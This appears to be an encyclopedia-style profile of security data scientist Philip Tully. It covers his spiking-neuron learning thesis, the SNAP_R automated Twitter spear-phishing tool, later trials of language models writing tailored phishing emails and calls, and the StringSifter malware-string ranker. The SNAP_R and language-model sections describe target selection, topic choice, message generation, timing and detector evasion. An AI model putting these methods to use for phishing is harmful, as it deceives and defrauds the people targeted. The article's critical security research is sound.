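# Philip Tully: from computational neuroscience to security data science

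## Career and doctoral research on learning in the brain

Philip Tully is a data scientist who works on computer security and trained in computational neuroscience, the study of the brain through mathematical models and simulation. He is best known for two talks at Black Hat, an annual security conference. In 2016, he and John Seymour presented a program that wrote deceptive Twitter posts tailored to each recipient. In 2020, he and Lee Foster showed how cheaply an impostor could adapt published neural networks to fake a person's face, voice or posts. Between the talks, he worked on software that helps analysts find useful clues in malware. For his doctorate, he studied how brain cells might learn by keeping running statistics on one another's activity.

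### Career

Tully has a BA in computer science from Vassar College, according to ZeroFox's *Phil Tully*, an author page on a former employer's site. He took a job in security before finishing his doctorate, a joint degree of the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm and the University of Edinburgh. By August 2016 he was a senior data scientist at ZeroFOX, a Baltimore company that deals with threats on social media. Black Hat's *Philip Tully*, his speaker biography from that time, describes the move into security as recent and the doctorate as "all-but-defended". He defended his thesis, *Spike-Based Bayesian-Hebbian Learning in Cortical and Subcortical Microcircuits* (2017), at KTH on 9 May 2017. Anders Lansner was his supervisor, and Gordon Pipa was the opponent, the outside scholar who questions the candidate at a Swedish defence.

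By 2019 Tully was a staff data scientist at the security company FireEye. He still had that title in August 2020, when he gave the second Black Hat talk, *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations* (Tully and Foster, 2020). RSA Conference's undated biography, *Philip Tully*, lists him as FireEye's manager of data science, presumably a later post.

His known conference record is short:

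- 2016: Black Hat USA and DEF CON
- 2017: NeurIPS Workshop on Machine Deception, with Seymour
- 2019: DerbyCon and Texas Cyber Summit
- 2020: Black Hat USA, held online, with Foster
- 2021: Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS), as a co-author

The 2017 entry comes from a slide in which Tully (2020) listed his earlier work and linked to a paper, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (2018). His FireEye biography also mentions the RSA Conference, without a year. For the 2021 entry, the programme, *2021 Presentations* (2021), lists only Sunil Vasisht for the talk, but the abstract, *Annotating Malware Disassembly Functions Using Neural Machine Translation*, also names Tully and Gibble. The three trained models to suggest readable names for the functions inside malicious programs.

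All three gave their affiliation as Mandiant, but this does not mean that Tully had changed jobs, because Mandiant was FireEye's new name. According to Google Cloud's *Kevin Mandia*, a biography of Mandiant's founder, FireEye bought Mandiant in December 2013 and renamed itself Mandiant, Inc. in October 2021. CAMLIS (2021) met a few weeks later, on 4 and 5 November. Mandiant became part of Google Cloud in September 2022.

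Tully reportedly moved to Google as well, but searches found no dated primary page that gives him a title at Google Cloud or at Mandiant. The posts and patents that link him to Google don't confirm the move. Google's cloud site hosts the post that he and Foster wrote to accompany their 2020 talk, and *Attention is All They Need*, by Rahman, Tully and Foster, but both are FireEye posts that have since moved to a new address. Patent Leaderboard's *Philip Tully* lists three patents under Google, granted in 2023 and 2024. Patents can change owners, however, and CapEdge, another patent listing, gives one of the three a filing date of 27 June 2019, more than three years before Google acquired Mandiant.

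### Two kinds of neural network

Tully has worked with neural networks throughout his career, but of two rather different kinds. In machine learning, a neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength, or "weight", of its connection, adds up the products and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the errors and adjusts the weights to make the errors smaller.

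Tully's security work uses pre-trained models, fine-tuning and generative models. A pre-trained model is a network that someone has trained on a large general dataset and published for reuse. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, which, as Tully and Foster point out, takes less data, time and money than starting from scratch. A generative model produces new text, images or sound resembling its training data.

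The networks in his thesis simulate brain tissue. A real neuron holds a voltage across its membrane. Input from other neurons raises or lowers the voltage, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron emits a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other cells through connections called synapses. In Tully's model neurons, the voltage drifts towards −70 millivolts without input, the threshold is −55 millivolts, and after each spike the neuron cannot spike again for two milliseconds. The timing and frequency of the spikes carry information.

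Because no outside algorithm measures errors in such a network, each synapse has to change based on what happens at its own two ends. The classic proposal is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a connection grows stronger when the neurons on both sides of it are active together. In its simplest form, this rule is known to be unstable. A stronger connection makes the two neurons fire together more often, which strengthens the connection again and leads to runaway excitation. Weakening can also reinforce itself until the network falls silent. Tully's thesis starts from the question of how brain circuits keep working even though they change throughout life.

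### A weight that measures surprise

His answer builds on the Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Network (BCPNN), a learning rule that Lansner had developed earlier with Örjan Ekeberg and Anders Holst. Tully, Hennig and Lansner applied it to spiking neurons in *Synaptic and nonsynaptic plasticity approximating probabilistic inference* (2014), and they state explicitly that the underlying theory was not new.

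The theory treats a neuron as a small classifier. Suppose that neuron *j* stands for the class "animal" and its input neurons stand for observed features such as a shape, a colour or a size. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the class once the features are known. If the features are independent of one another, the calculation breaks up into one factor per feature:

P(animal | features) = P(animal) × [P(feature 1 | animal) / P(feature 1)] × [P(feature 2 | animal) / P(feature 2)] × …

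Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum is something a neuron can compute, since it adds up its inputs anyway. Each feature contributes one term, which becomes the weight of its connection. The prior probability of the class contributes another, called the bias:

w = ln( P_ij / (P_i P_j) )  and  β = ln P_j

Here P_i and P_j are the probabilities that each neuron is active, and P_ij is the probability that both are. If the two neurons were independent, they would be active together with probability P_i × P_j. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio of P_ij to this product.

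Take two neurons that are each active a tenth of the time. Chance alone would make them coincide 0.01 of the time. Three possible values of the true joint probability give these results:

| Joint probability P_ij | Ratio to chance | Weight w | Probability that j is active, given i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | +1.61 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 0.02 |

The weight and the bias together determine the last column. The bias is ln 0.1, or −2.30. In the first row, the active input adds 1.61 to give −0.69, and *e* to the power −0.69 is 0.5. This one piece of evidence raises the probability the neuron represents from a prior of 10% to 50%.

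Two such inputs at once would give 0.1 × 5 × 5 = 2.5, but a probability can't exceed 1. This can happen because the features of real objects are seldom independent, and a rule that assumes they are will count overlapping evidence twice. BCPNN prevents totals above 1 by arranging neurons in groups whose members inhibit each other, so that their activity always adds up to one and the neuron for the best-supported alternative is the most active.

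Bias and weight have separate functions, and a neuron can have a very low bias and a very high weight at the same time. A rare feature can still be highly informative. Tully and colleagues give the example of "pink", which is rare among animals and would point to "animal" only if the training examples had included a flamingo.

A real synapse does not switch between exciting and inhibiting its target, so the model's negative weights need a biological explanation. In the paper's interpretation, one model weight represents two parallel routes, a direct excitatory connection and an indirect route through an inhibitory cell. Circuits of this kind have some experimental support. The interpretation also requires the inhibitory route to learn, which is assumed in the model but not simulated.

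### Estimating probabilities from single spikes

The 2014 paper's main contribution is a way for a synapse to estimate the probabilities P_i, P_j and P_ij from spikes as they arrive. It uses memory traces, which are quantities that jump when a spike arrives and then decay. Each trace is a running average of recent activity that gives newer spikes more weight. The method uses three of these averages in sequence, each slower than the one before.

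The fastest, the Z trace, fades over 5 to 100 milliseconds. Each neuron has one, scaled so that a neuron firing at its assumed maximum of 20 spikes a second has a trace of about 1, which stands for certainty. The Z traces feed the E traces, which last from a tenth of a second to a second. At this stage a joint trace appears as well, driven by the product of the two neurons' Z traces. The product is large only when both are high, so it registers spikes that fall close together in time. Last come the P traces, which change slowly and supply the three probabilities in the formula:

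τ dP/dt = κ (E − P)

P drifts towards the current value of E, and a larger time constant τ makes it drift more slowly. Tully and colleagues mostly set τ to 10 seconds to keep the simulations short, although the biological processes they had in mind can last for days or months. The factor κ represents a chemical signal, such as dopamine, that controls learning, and no learning occurs when κ is zero.

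The gate lets the same mechanism learn from delayed rewards. In one simulation, a reward came one to two seconds after two neurons had fired together. With an E trace of one second, some memory of the coincidence remained when the reward opened the gate, and the connection grew stronger. With a trace of a tenth of a second, the memory had faded by then, and the connection did not change.

Tully and colleagues modelled the bias as a current in the cell membrane that holds a neuron back if it has seldom been active, so part of the memory is stored in the cell's excitability and not in any synapse. To test the idea, they simulated an experiment on slices of rat entorhinal cortex, in which repeated pulses of current had pushed silent neurons to higher and higher levels of sustained firing and opposite pulses had brought them back down. The model neuron did the same. However, they had lengthened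 the slow time constant to 60 seconds to get firing levels like those in the slices, which makes the match weaker evidence for the idea. They note that other experiments on excitability have found changes over similar times.

### What the 2014 simulations found

Tully and colleagues first checked the spiking version against the older, abstract rule. They fed both the same five kinds of activity pattern and averaged 100 runs. The weights changed in nearly the same way in both versions. When one neuron was active and the other quiet, the weight fell and eventually turned negative, as the formula requires.

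The result most relevant to the thesis's puzzle concerns stability. One neuron received input from 1,000 others, each firing at random about five times a second. The weights rose at first and then settled into a bell-shaped distribution around zero, while the receiving neuron kept firing at a steady average of seven spikes a second. The weights settled around zero because, when neurons fire at constant rates with no particular relation to each other, P_ij approaches P_i × P_j, so the ratio in the formula approaches 1 and its logarithm approaches zero. Other models of Hebbian learning add a separate mechanism or carefully tune their parameters to hold the weights in check, but in this model the definition of the weight is enough.

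A neuron whose input weights average zero will hardly respond to its inputs, so the authors shifted all the weights upwards in these experiments. They acknowledge that no such shift would occur biologically. The simulation shows that the weights stay within bounds, but it is weaker evidence that a network without the shift would maintain a healthy level of activity.

A second experiment tested whether the network could remain stable without losing what it had learned. Of the 1,000 inputs, 100 fired in partial synchrony (a correlation of 0.2) and the other 900 fired independently at the same rate. The synchronised group ended with an average weight of 0.34 and the rest with −0.03, a gap of about two standard deviations. As the correlation increased, the synchronised group's weights grew and the others shrank, while the total stayed roughly constant. The inputs therefore competed for influence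 without an explicit rule for competition.

The paper ends with a small demonstration of inference in which two groups of input neurons, X and Y, were connected to two output groups, with 30 neurons in each group. For ten seconds the authors alternated between switching on X with its partner output group and Y with its partner. Afterwards, either input alone drove its partner to nearly 20 spikes a second. When both inputs were on, or neither, the two output groups took turns being the more active one, and each averaged about half the maximum rate.

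The network handled the ambiguous cases correctly, but the test was easy. The two alternatives were equally common in training, so these cases were exact ties, and the network never had to weigh strong evidence for one class against weaker evidence for the other. The authors also switched off the connections' effect during training and froze the connections during recall, so the network did not learn and act at the same time. They only discussed how BCPNN compares with rival accounts of probabilistic computation in neurons, and left benchmarks for later work. The simulations make a good case that one rule can produce several effects that biologists had measured separately, but they do not show whether the brain uses that rule.

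### Learning sequences

The next step was a network that could hold whole memories and recall them in order. Tully's abstract for the seminar *Spike-Based Probabilistic Computation Underlying Sequence Learning* starts from the idea of an attractor memory, in which each memory is a pattern of raised firing across pools of neurons. The neurons in a pattern excite each other, so when the network's activity comes close to that pattern, it tends to settle there and stay. In a second seminar, *Spike-Based Bayesian Learning in Neocortical Microcircuits*, Tully proposed that BCPNN could learn the connections such a network needs.

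An ordinary attractor network gets stuck in this way, which helps it recognise a face but prevents it from replaying a tune. In *Spike-Based Bayesian-Hebbian Learning of Temporal Sequences*, Tully, Lindén and colleagues (2016) asked how circuits in the neocortex could reliably store and replay sequences. They proposed a modular network with "meta-stable" patterns, each of which holds for a while and then gives way to the next.

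For this to work, the connection from one pattern to its successor has to be stronger than the connection back. The 2014 paper had already described how the fast traces could produce this difference, because the two neurons at a synapse can have Z traces of different lengths. Suppose the sending neuron's trace lasts 100 milliseconds and the receiving neuron's lasts 10. If the sender fires first and the receiver 50 milliseconds later, about 61% of the sender's trace remains to overlap with the receiver's. If the receiver fires 50 milliseconds before the sender, less than 1% of its trace remains when the sender fires. The synapse therefore records mainly the order "sender, then receiver", and a chain of such synapses replays a sequence forwards. If the two lengths were swapped, the chain would run backwards.

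In the thesis, Tully tied this work together with the claim that several interacting forms of plasticity can coordinate different kinds of learning within a single large network. He names learning from reward, completing a pattern from a part of it, and moving from one pattern to another.

### What carried over to security

Tully claims only a modest link between the two careers in his conference biographies, neither of which mentions BCPNN. According to the 2016 Black Hat biography, he went from learning patterns of spikes in models of neural circuits to learning patterns in text and images at ZeroFOX, and brought with him a long familiarity with machine learning and artificial neural networks. The later RSA Conference biography calls him a "hackademic" interested in applying "brain-inspired algorithms" to both defence and attack.

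## Automated spear phishing with John Seymour at ZeroFOX

Tully's first public work in security was an attack tool. At Black Hat in August 2016, he and John Seymour presented SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance), a program that chose people on Twitter and sent each of them a link in a post on a subject they often wrote about. Seymour was a data scientist at ZeroFOX and a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, where he studied malware datasets. By 2018 he had moved to Salesforce.

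SNAP_R automated spear phishing, a form of social engineering, which means manipulating a person into an action, such as clicking a link, that serves the attacker. In ordinary phishing, the attacker sends deceptive messages in bulk. Almost everyone ignores them, but they cost so little to send that a few victims are enough. In spear phishing, the attacker studies one person and tailors the message to them, which succeeds more often but takes more work. Seymour said it took "tens of minutes per target" in MIT Technology Review's *This AI Will Craft Tweets That You’ll Never Know Are Spam* (2016).

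### The argument for automation

In *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, their white paper for the conference, Seymour and Tully argued that an attacker no longer had to choose between the reach of bulk phishing and the success of tailored messages, because a program could read people's posts and write to them accordingly. Security researchers had used machine learning mostly for defence, to filter spam or recognise malware, but attackers could learn from data as well. Social networks gave them plenty of it, along with an audience used to careless writing. Seymour and Tully said they were publishing the work to raise awareness of the danger and to let companies test their own staff.

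Earlier in 2016, Robbie Gallagher had presented Honey-Phish, a program that wrote emails to phishers to get them to click a link that would reveal their location. Only 2 of 41 responded. Seymour and Tully blamed the text, which did not read as if a person had written it. They expected clumsy text to do better on Twitter, where posts were limited to 140 characters and bad grammar was normal. Gallagher's result is weak support for this reasoning, because his targets were phishers, who had more reason than most people to distrust a strange email.

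The replies from SNAP_R's own recipients are better evidence. According to MIT Technology Review, some of them said the link was broken and asked for it again. The same article quotes a sceptic, Mike Murray of the security company Lookout, who pointed out that even Google's email app could suggest only one-sentence replies, so he doubted that he could produce a convincing phishing email himself. Murray was right about email in 2016, but a phishing message on Twitter needed only one sentence.

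### How SNAP_R worked

The program first sorted users into groups with similar profiles and levels of activity, and selected people from the group that seemed most valuable or most likely to respond. It then chose a topic for each person by counting the words in their posts and taking the most frequent one, leaving out common words such as prepositions. Seymour and Tully tried more complex methods and found them no more effective. A text model then wrote a post starting from that topic, and the program sent it during the hour when the person usually posted most.

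SNAP_R could generate text with either of two models. One, a Markov model, chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous word in the training text. Suppose "good" appears ten times in someone's posts, followed six times by "morning" and four times by "coffee". After "good", the model picks "morning" with a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" with a probability of 0.4. The next choice depends only on the new word, so each pair of neighbouring words is plausible, but the whole sentence may make no sense.

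The other model was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network that also generates text word by word but carries a memory forward, so a word at the start of a sentence can influence one at the end. At each step, units called gates control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new word to add, and how much of the result to use in predicting the next word.

The LSTM wrote better text but took days to train and would have needed retraining for each language. The Markov model learned in seconds from the target's own posts, so it worked in any language, but it did badly with people who posted little, and it sometimes brought up outdated subjects. In their slides, also titled *Weaponizing Data Science for Social Engineering*, the two researchers rated the LSTM's accuracy "high" and the Markov model's "medium". They gave no separate click rates for the two models.

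### Two tests on Twitter users

In the first test, SNAP_R sent 90 posts to people who had used the hashtag #cat. The links led to Google's home page, so clicking did no harm, but the recipients had not agreed to take part in an experiment. After two hours, 17% of recipients had opened the link. After two days, the figure was between 30% and 66%.

The range is wide because software also opens links. Social networks, for instance, visit new links to check them against lists of malicious sites. All 90 links had received visits by the end, so counting every visited link would have given a rate of 100%. Visits to 27 of them (30%) came through Twitter's own link service, which Seymour and Tully took as a sign that a person was using the official web application. Another 36% received visits from countries where they thought an automated checker was unlikely to be operating. The 66% includes both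 groups.

The lower figure is better supported, though it may leave out people who opened the link in some other way. It is also imprecise, since a measured rate of 30% among 90 people is compatible with a true rate of about 21% to 40%. In the press, The Register's *Hackers unleash smart Twitter phishing tool that snags two in three users* put the top of the range in its headline, while Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA Researchers Present Deep Sea Phishing Exercise* gave the rate as 30% to 35%.

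The second test was a two-hour contest between SNAP_R and one person. The program ran without its timing step, because waiting for each target's busiest hour would have made its speed hard to measure. Seymour and Tully published two versions of the person's result, one in the 2016 slides and one in *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*:

| | SNAP_R | Person (2018 paper) | Person (2016 slides) |
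|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 819 | 129 | about 200 |
| Clicks, at most | 275 | 49 | 49 |
| Click-through rate | 34% | 38% | about 25% |

By the 2018 figures, SNAP_R got 5.6 times as many clicks as the person because it reached 6.3 times as many people. The person did slightly better per message, although a difference of four percentage points could easily be chance with only 129 targets. By the 2016 figures, SNAP_R also did better per message. The change is presumably a correction, since the later number is exact and the earlier one is round, but the 2018 paper does not explain it.

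According to the slides, however, the person copied and pasted ready-made messages to users of different hashtags, which is bulk phishing by hand rather than spear phishing. The 2018 paper's claim that SNAP_R can "outperform humans manually performing the same task" therefore rests on total clicks, a single competitor, and a rather different task. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that tailoring made the difference, because the person's untailored messages drew clicks at about the same rate as the program's tailored ones. To measure the effect of tailoring, Seymour and Tully would have needed to send generic posts to a similar group at the same times, and they didn't do this in either test.

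Timing may have mattered more. Seymour and Tully report that the click-through rate fell drastically without the timing step. The 34% in the second test is an upper limit, so it should be compared with the 66% from the first test, not the 30%. A drop from 66% to 34% would fit their remark, but the two tests had different recipients, so timing may not fully explain it.

### The comparison with a 45% success rate

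In 2016, Seymour and Tully called their result "comparable to the 45% reported for large-scale manual spear phishing efforts". A chart in the slides placed SNAP_R between bulk phishing, at 5% to 14%, and manual spear phishing, at 45%. Their source was *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014), a study of how criminals take over Google accounts, but the 45% in that study measures something else.

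Bursztein and colleagues examined 100 phishing pages that criminals had built with Google Forms. For each page, they divided the number of submitted forms by the number of page views. The rates averaged 13.7% and ranged from 3% to 45%. The researchers assumed that each submitted form contained a real password. The rates exclude people who received a message and ignored it, and the study does not report how many did. The pages were not examples of spear phishing. The "manual" in the study's subtitle refers to criminals who work through stolen accounts by hand instead of using automated networks.

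An attacker who wants passwords needs recipients to click a link and then enter their passwords. If 30% of recipients clicked and 13.7% of those filled in the form, about 4 in 100 recipients would give up their passwords. Even with the most effective page in the sample, the figure would be between 13 and 14 in 100.

The 2018 paper replaces the 45% with the study's average, which it correctly describes as the share of users who enter their credentials. But it then includes this average in the 5% to 14% "previously reported in large-scale campaigns", so it still compares clicking a link with entering a password. A fairer comparison is an earlier experiment it cites, in which 7% to 11% of people clicked a malicious link. SNAP_R's 30% is roughly three to four times as high, although the earlier experiment used email and different people.

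### Releasing a working tool

Seymour and Tully also released a version of SNAP_R for anyone to download. ZeroFox (2016) advertised it as a tool for education and penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack it and find its weaknesses. Their colleague Evan Blair added, in a Cipher Brief interview with all three titled *The Cybersecurity Fight*, that data from simulated attacks helps to train defensive software. In their slides, Seymour and Tully also argued that machine learning was becoming so automated that criminals would soon have this capability anyway. They suggested that users could protect themselves by avoiding links from strangers, reporting suspicious accounts and making their own accounts private, which left the program with nothing to read.

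None of this advice depended on releasing the code, since a talk and a set of results would have given the same warning. If criminals were going to build such a tool soon, a free one could only save them time. The best argument for the release is that a company needs a tool to test how its staff would respond. But the white paper also lists staff recruitment and "social engagement" as uses, which have little to do with defence, and ZeroFOX sold protection against the threat it was publicising.

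Tully told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that he did not expect widespread criminal use right away. About two years later, he wrote that there was no credible evidence of an AI-based attack outside the laboratory. This suggests that the release did no great damage early on, although victims would have had trouble recognising that a tweet was machine-written.

### Tully's view of attackers and defenders

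Tully set out his wider view in *Using defensive AI to strip cyberattackers of their advantage*, an article he wrote for VentureBeat while he was ZeroFOX's principal data scientist. ZeroFOX reprinted it around the time of the 2018 RSA Conference as *Attackers Have the Advantage in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*.

His main argument is that defensive models usually learn from examples that experts have labeled as harmless or malicious, while attackers can often manage with freely available data. The labels are slow and expensive to produce and hard to reuse. Security companies also keep their data to themselves for legal or commercial reasons, while researchers in fields such as image recognition make faster progress by sharing theirs. A defender has to stop nearly every attack, but an attacker may need to succeed only once in a hundred attempts. Tully expected free courses, cheap computing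 and pre-trained models to lower the skills required from the level of a doctoral thesis to that of a high school class.

SNAP_R fits this account only in part. Its text models needed no labels, and its makers could judge whether it worked by counting clicks. But Seymour and Tully were also short of data. No standard collection of phishing tweets existed, so they had to assemble their own training set from several sources. Tully recommended that defenders work around their shortage of labels by having experts label only the most informative examples, letting models learn from unlabelled data too, and adapting models from problems where labels are plentiful.

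He told The Cipher Brief that "it's the humans on Twitter who are vulnerable", not Twitter itself, and that people can mistake a program for a person on any digital medium. He also advised companies against leaving social media, since an impostor can most easily pose as a company that has no account.

### Trials with large language models

Large language models, far bigger successors to the text models of 2016, have since made it possible to test the pair's expectations properly. The two most useful trials counted real clicks and had the comparison groups that SNAP_R's tests lacked.

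Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Their program searched the web for each person, found accurate information in 88% of cases, and wrote an email based on the results. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a larger and more realistic trial, sending emails to more than 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Their program started with only each person's email address.

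| Trial | Recipients | Generic messages | Tailored by a program | Tailored by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP_R, two-hour contest | 948 | 38% | 34% | not tested |
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | about 7,700 | 3.9% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Both newer trials support the expectation that automatically tailored messages get many more clicks than generic ones. Their results differ on whether a program can match a person. It did in the smaller trial, but that trial split 101 people into four groups, so it could have missed a difference of ten or even twenty percentage points. Its participants had also signed up to receive emails and given their affiliation and field of work, which probably raised the click rates in every group. The university trial is better evidence of how people respond to ordinary email, and in it the human writers got more than twice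 as many clicks as the program.

That gap may not last. Czybik and colleagues used only open models on their own computers, did not try to optimise the attack, and describe their result as a conservative lower bound. Heiding and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models that newer ones have since overtaken.

SNAP_R's contest had already suggested that a program can be worth using even if it doesn't match a person. In the university trial, tailoring an email automatically cost about $0.03, so emailing 1,000 recipients would cost about $30 and get about 100 clicks. Human writers would get about 242 clicks, but they would need around 167 hours even at ten minutes per message. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

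Seymour and Tully were also right that public posts reveal enough to personalize a phishing message. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) studied 200 public Instagram accounts and found that just 10 to 15 posts gave a language model enough context to write a targeted email. The emails usually contained only one or two true details about the target, and the model made up the rest. The researchers did not send the emails to the account holders, so the study is evidence only of how convincing the messages looked.

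More detail doesn't always help. In the university trial, people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 working adults simulated phishing emails with four levels of detail about their jobs. With each extra level, the odds that people said they'd click rose by 28%, but wrong or vague details made them suspicious. The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers suggest what makes a message believable but can't predict how many people would click in practice.

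A click on a phishing link does not show that the person would also give up a password, which is still a problem for this research. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies of phishing with language models. They found that most assessed whether a text looked like plausible phishing, while fewer measured clicks, disclosures or payments. One exception used scripted phone calls with live, machine-generated replies. About half of the people called gave away sensitive information, some despite a clear warning.

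The pair chose Twitter partly because machine-written text was too clumsy for email, but that is no longer an obstacle, and both of the newer trials used email. Tully's argument about labels is also somewhat weaker now that general-purpose models can recognise phishing without special training. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, it was right 97.25% of the time and flagged no legitimate ones. But attackers can adapt to such filters. Chen and colleagues describe work in which invented personal details made phishing emails harder for existing detectors to catch.

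## Ranking clues in malware at FireEye

After building an attack tool, Tully turned to helping malware analysts at FireEye. In September 2019, he and three colleagues released StringSifter, a free program that sorts the text inside a suspicious file to put the most useful pieces first.

His co-developers belonged to FLARE, FireEye's reverse-engineering team. According to the conference listing *StringSifter* (Tully, Gibble and colleagues, 2019), Matthew Haigh developed automation tools for detecting malware, and Jay Gibble had worked in research and development for more than 20 years. Michael Sikorski ran FLARE and had co-written the book *Practical Malware Analysis*.

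### Thousands of strings, few clues

Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without its source code. Analysts often begin by examining a malware file without running it, and early on they list its printable text with a program called Strings. If the malware contacts a web address, changes the Windows registry or copies itself to a particular folder, the address or path may appear in the list. These clues can help the analyst detect the malware on other computers or cut it off from the server that controls it.

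Most of the list is noise, because Strings picks up any run of three or more printable characters followed by a zero byte. *Learning to Rank Strings Output for Speedier Malware Analysis* (Tully, 2019) gives the example of four bytes that come out as "1337" but may be a memory address or a processor instruction. The developers' abstract for CAMLIS (2019) mentions 3.1 billion strings from 400,000 malicious Windows files, or about 7,750 per file. An analyst scrolling through that many lines gets tired and can miss an important one.

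A program called yarGen scored strings before StringSifter did. *LLMDYara* (Wang and Cheng, 2025) describes it as using a naive Bayes model to pick out text for malware-detection rules. Such a model treats each feature as independent evidence, as the learning rule in Tully's thesis did.

### Why a ranking suits the task

A ranked list lets each analyst start at the top and stop when time runs out. A yes-or-no classifier needs a cutoff between relevant and irrelevant strings, and no single cutoff suits both an analyst with five minutes and one with a whole day. Ranking also makes mistakes less harmful, because a misjudged string only moves down the list instead of being discarded.

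Relevant strings are also rare. Tully put the average at roughly 100 per file. If a file had 7,750 strings and 100 were relevant, a classifier that rejected every string would be right 98.7% of the time but would find none of the relevant ones.

The developers therefore used learning to rank, a family of methods for training a model to order items by relevance, as a search engine does. The suspicious file corresponds to the search query, and its strings to the web pages.

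### Labels from rules

The model learned to rank strings from examples labelled by relevance. The version that Tully described in May 2019 used more than 18 million strings from over 25,000 files, and each string had a label from 0 (irrelevant) to 7 (most relevant). Labelling them by hand would have taken 25,000 hours at five seconds per string.

The team used weak supervision instead, in which experts write rules and a program applies them to produce approximate labels. FLARE's analysts supplied the rules, and a system called Snorkel combined them. Snorkel estimates how reliable each rule is from how the rules agree and disagree, then gives more weight to the more reliable ones.

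A simplified example with two labels, "relevant" and "irrelevant", shows how this differs from a majority vote. Suppose two rules, each right 60% of the time, mark a string as relevant, and a third, right 90% of the time, marks it as irrelevant. A majority vote would label the string relevant. But if the rules are independent and both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the string is relevant are 1.5 × 1.5 ÷ 9, or 0.25, which is a probability of 20%. If the first two rules look for nearly the same thing, they should count as little more than one rule, and the probability falls towards 14%. Snorkel allows for this kind of overlap.

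This was a practical answer to the shortage of labels that Tully had described at ZeroFOX. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, 2019) reported that an industrial version of Snorkel could save people from labelling tens of thousands of examples. But rules make mistakes, as Tully acknowledged, and they may make the same mistake on every string of a certain kind.

### How the model learns an order

The program first turns each string into a set of numbers, called features. One is Shannon entropy, which measures how varied the characters are. The string "aaaaaaaa" has an entropy of zero, while a string of eight different characters has three bits per character. Other features record which characters tend to occur together and whether the string contains a file path, a web address or the name of a Windows function.

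The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, not a neural network. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and outputs a number. Training adds trees one at a time, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain, and the final score is a weighted sum of the trees' outputs.

Mandiant's patent on the work, *Systems and methods for automated cybersecurity analysis of extracted binary string sets*, describes a pairwise method that trains a model to put each pair of strings in the right order, whereas ordinary training penalises a model for missing the correct label. Scores of 2.1 and 2.0 would be poor estimates for strings labelled 7 and 0, but they would rank the two correctly. Tully's May 2019 post describes a different calculation, in which the trees estimate the probability of each label and the score is the average of the labels, weighted by those probabilities.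 A string with an even chance of being a 7 or a 1 would score 4.

Tully illustrated the result with a small malicious file containing 44 strings. The model ranked network addresses first, then registry entries, then information about the user. It ranked common Windows function names and leftovers of the file format last.

### Measuring the quality of a ranking

The team measured quality with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a standard score for search engines. Each string contributes a "gain" that depends on its true relevance. The calculation divides the gain by a discount that grows with the string's position, so a good string counts for less if it appears far down the list. Adding up the results gives the discounted cumulative gain:

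DCG = Σ (2^r − 1) / log₂(position + 1)

Here *r* is the relevance of the string at each position. Dividing this total by the total for the best possible order gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. Tully did not give a formula for the gain, but 2^r − 1 is a common choice.

Take three strings with relevance 3, 1 and 0. Their gains are 7, 1 and 0, and the table shows what each position contributes in three different orders:

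| Position | Gain divided by | Order 3, 1, 0 (ideal) | Order 3, 0, 1 | Order 0, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| DCG | | 7.63 | 7.50 | 4.13 |
| nDCG | | 1 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

Swapping the two weaker strings hardly changes the score, but moving the best one to the bottom cuts it almost in half. If the gain were simply the relevance, the last two orders would score 0.96 and 0.59, so the choice of formula affects how much the score falls when a good clue is ranked low.

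### The test against analysts' reports

For the test, the team used malware reports that FireEye's reverse engineers had written over more than seven years. The strings the engineers had identified as relevant served as the correct answers. The team calculated nDCG for the first 100 strings from each file, once in the order Strings produced and once in the model's order.

The model's scores were better, and Tully concluded that it had learned something that carried over to new files. But he published the scores only as a graph of the two distributions, without giving an average or the size of the improvement. The CAMLIS abstract mentions good scores on unseen files but doesn't give a number either.

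Using analysts' reports was a good choice, because people had picked out those strings during real investigations. But the baseline was easy to beat, since Strings doesn't sort its output by relevance. Sorting the strings with FLARE's labelling rules alone would have been a harder comparison. The published results don't rule out that those rules would have worked as well as the trained model, which would then have added little.

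The reports are also an incomplete record of useful strings, because an analyst may leave one out when a better one shows the same thing. The test would then count the omitted string as irrelevant. FLARE's analysts also supplied the knowledge behind the training labels, so the test measures agreement with one team's judgement. The developers did not report whether StringSifter saved analysts any time. In *Open Sourcing StringSifter* (Tully, 2019), Tully mentioned "great initial internal feedback" from users ranging from trainees to expert researchers, but gave no measurements.

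### Disagreement, hidden text and decoys

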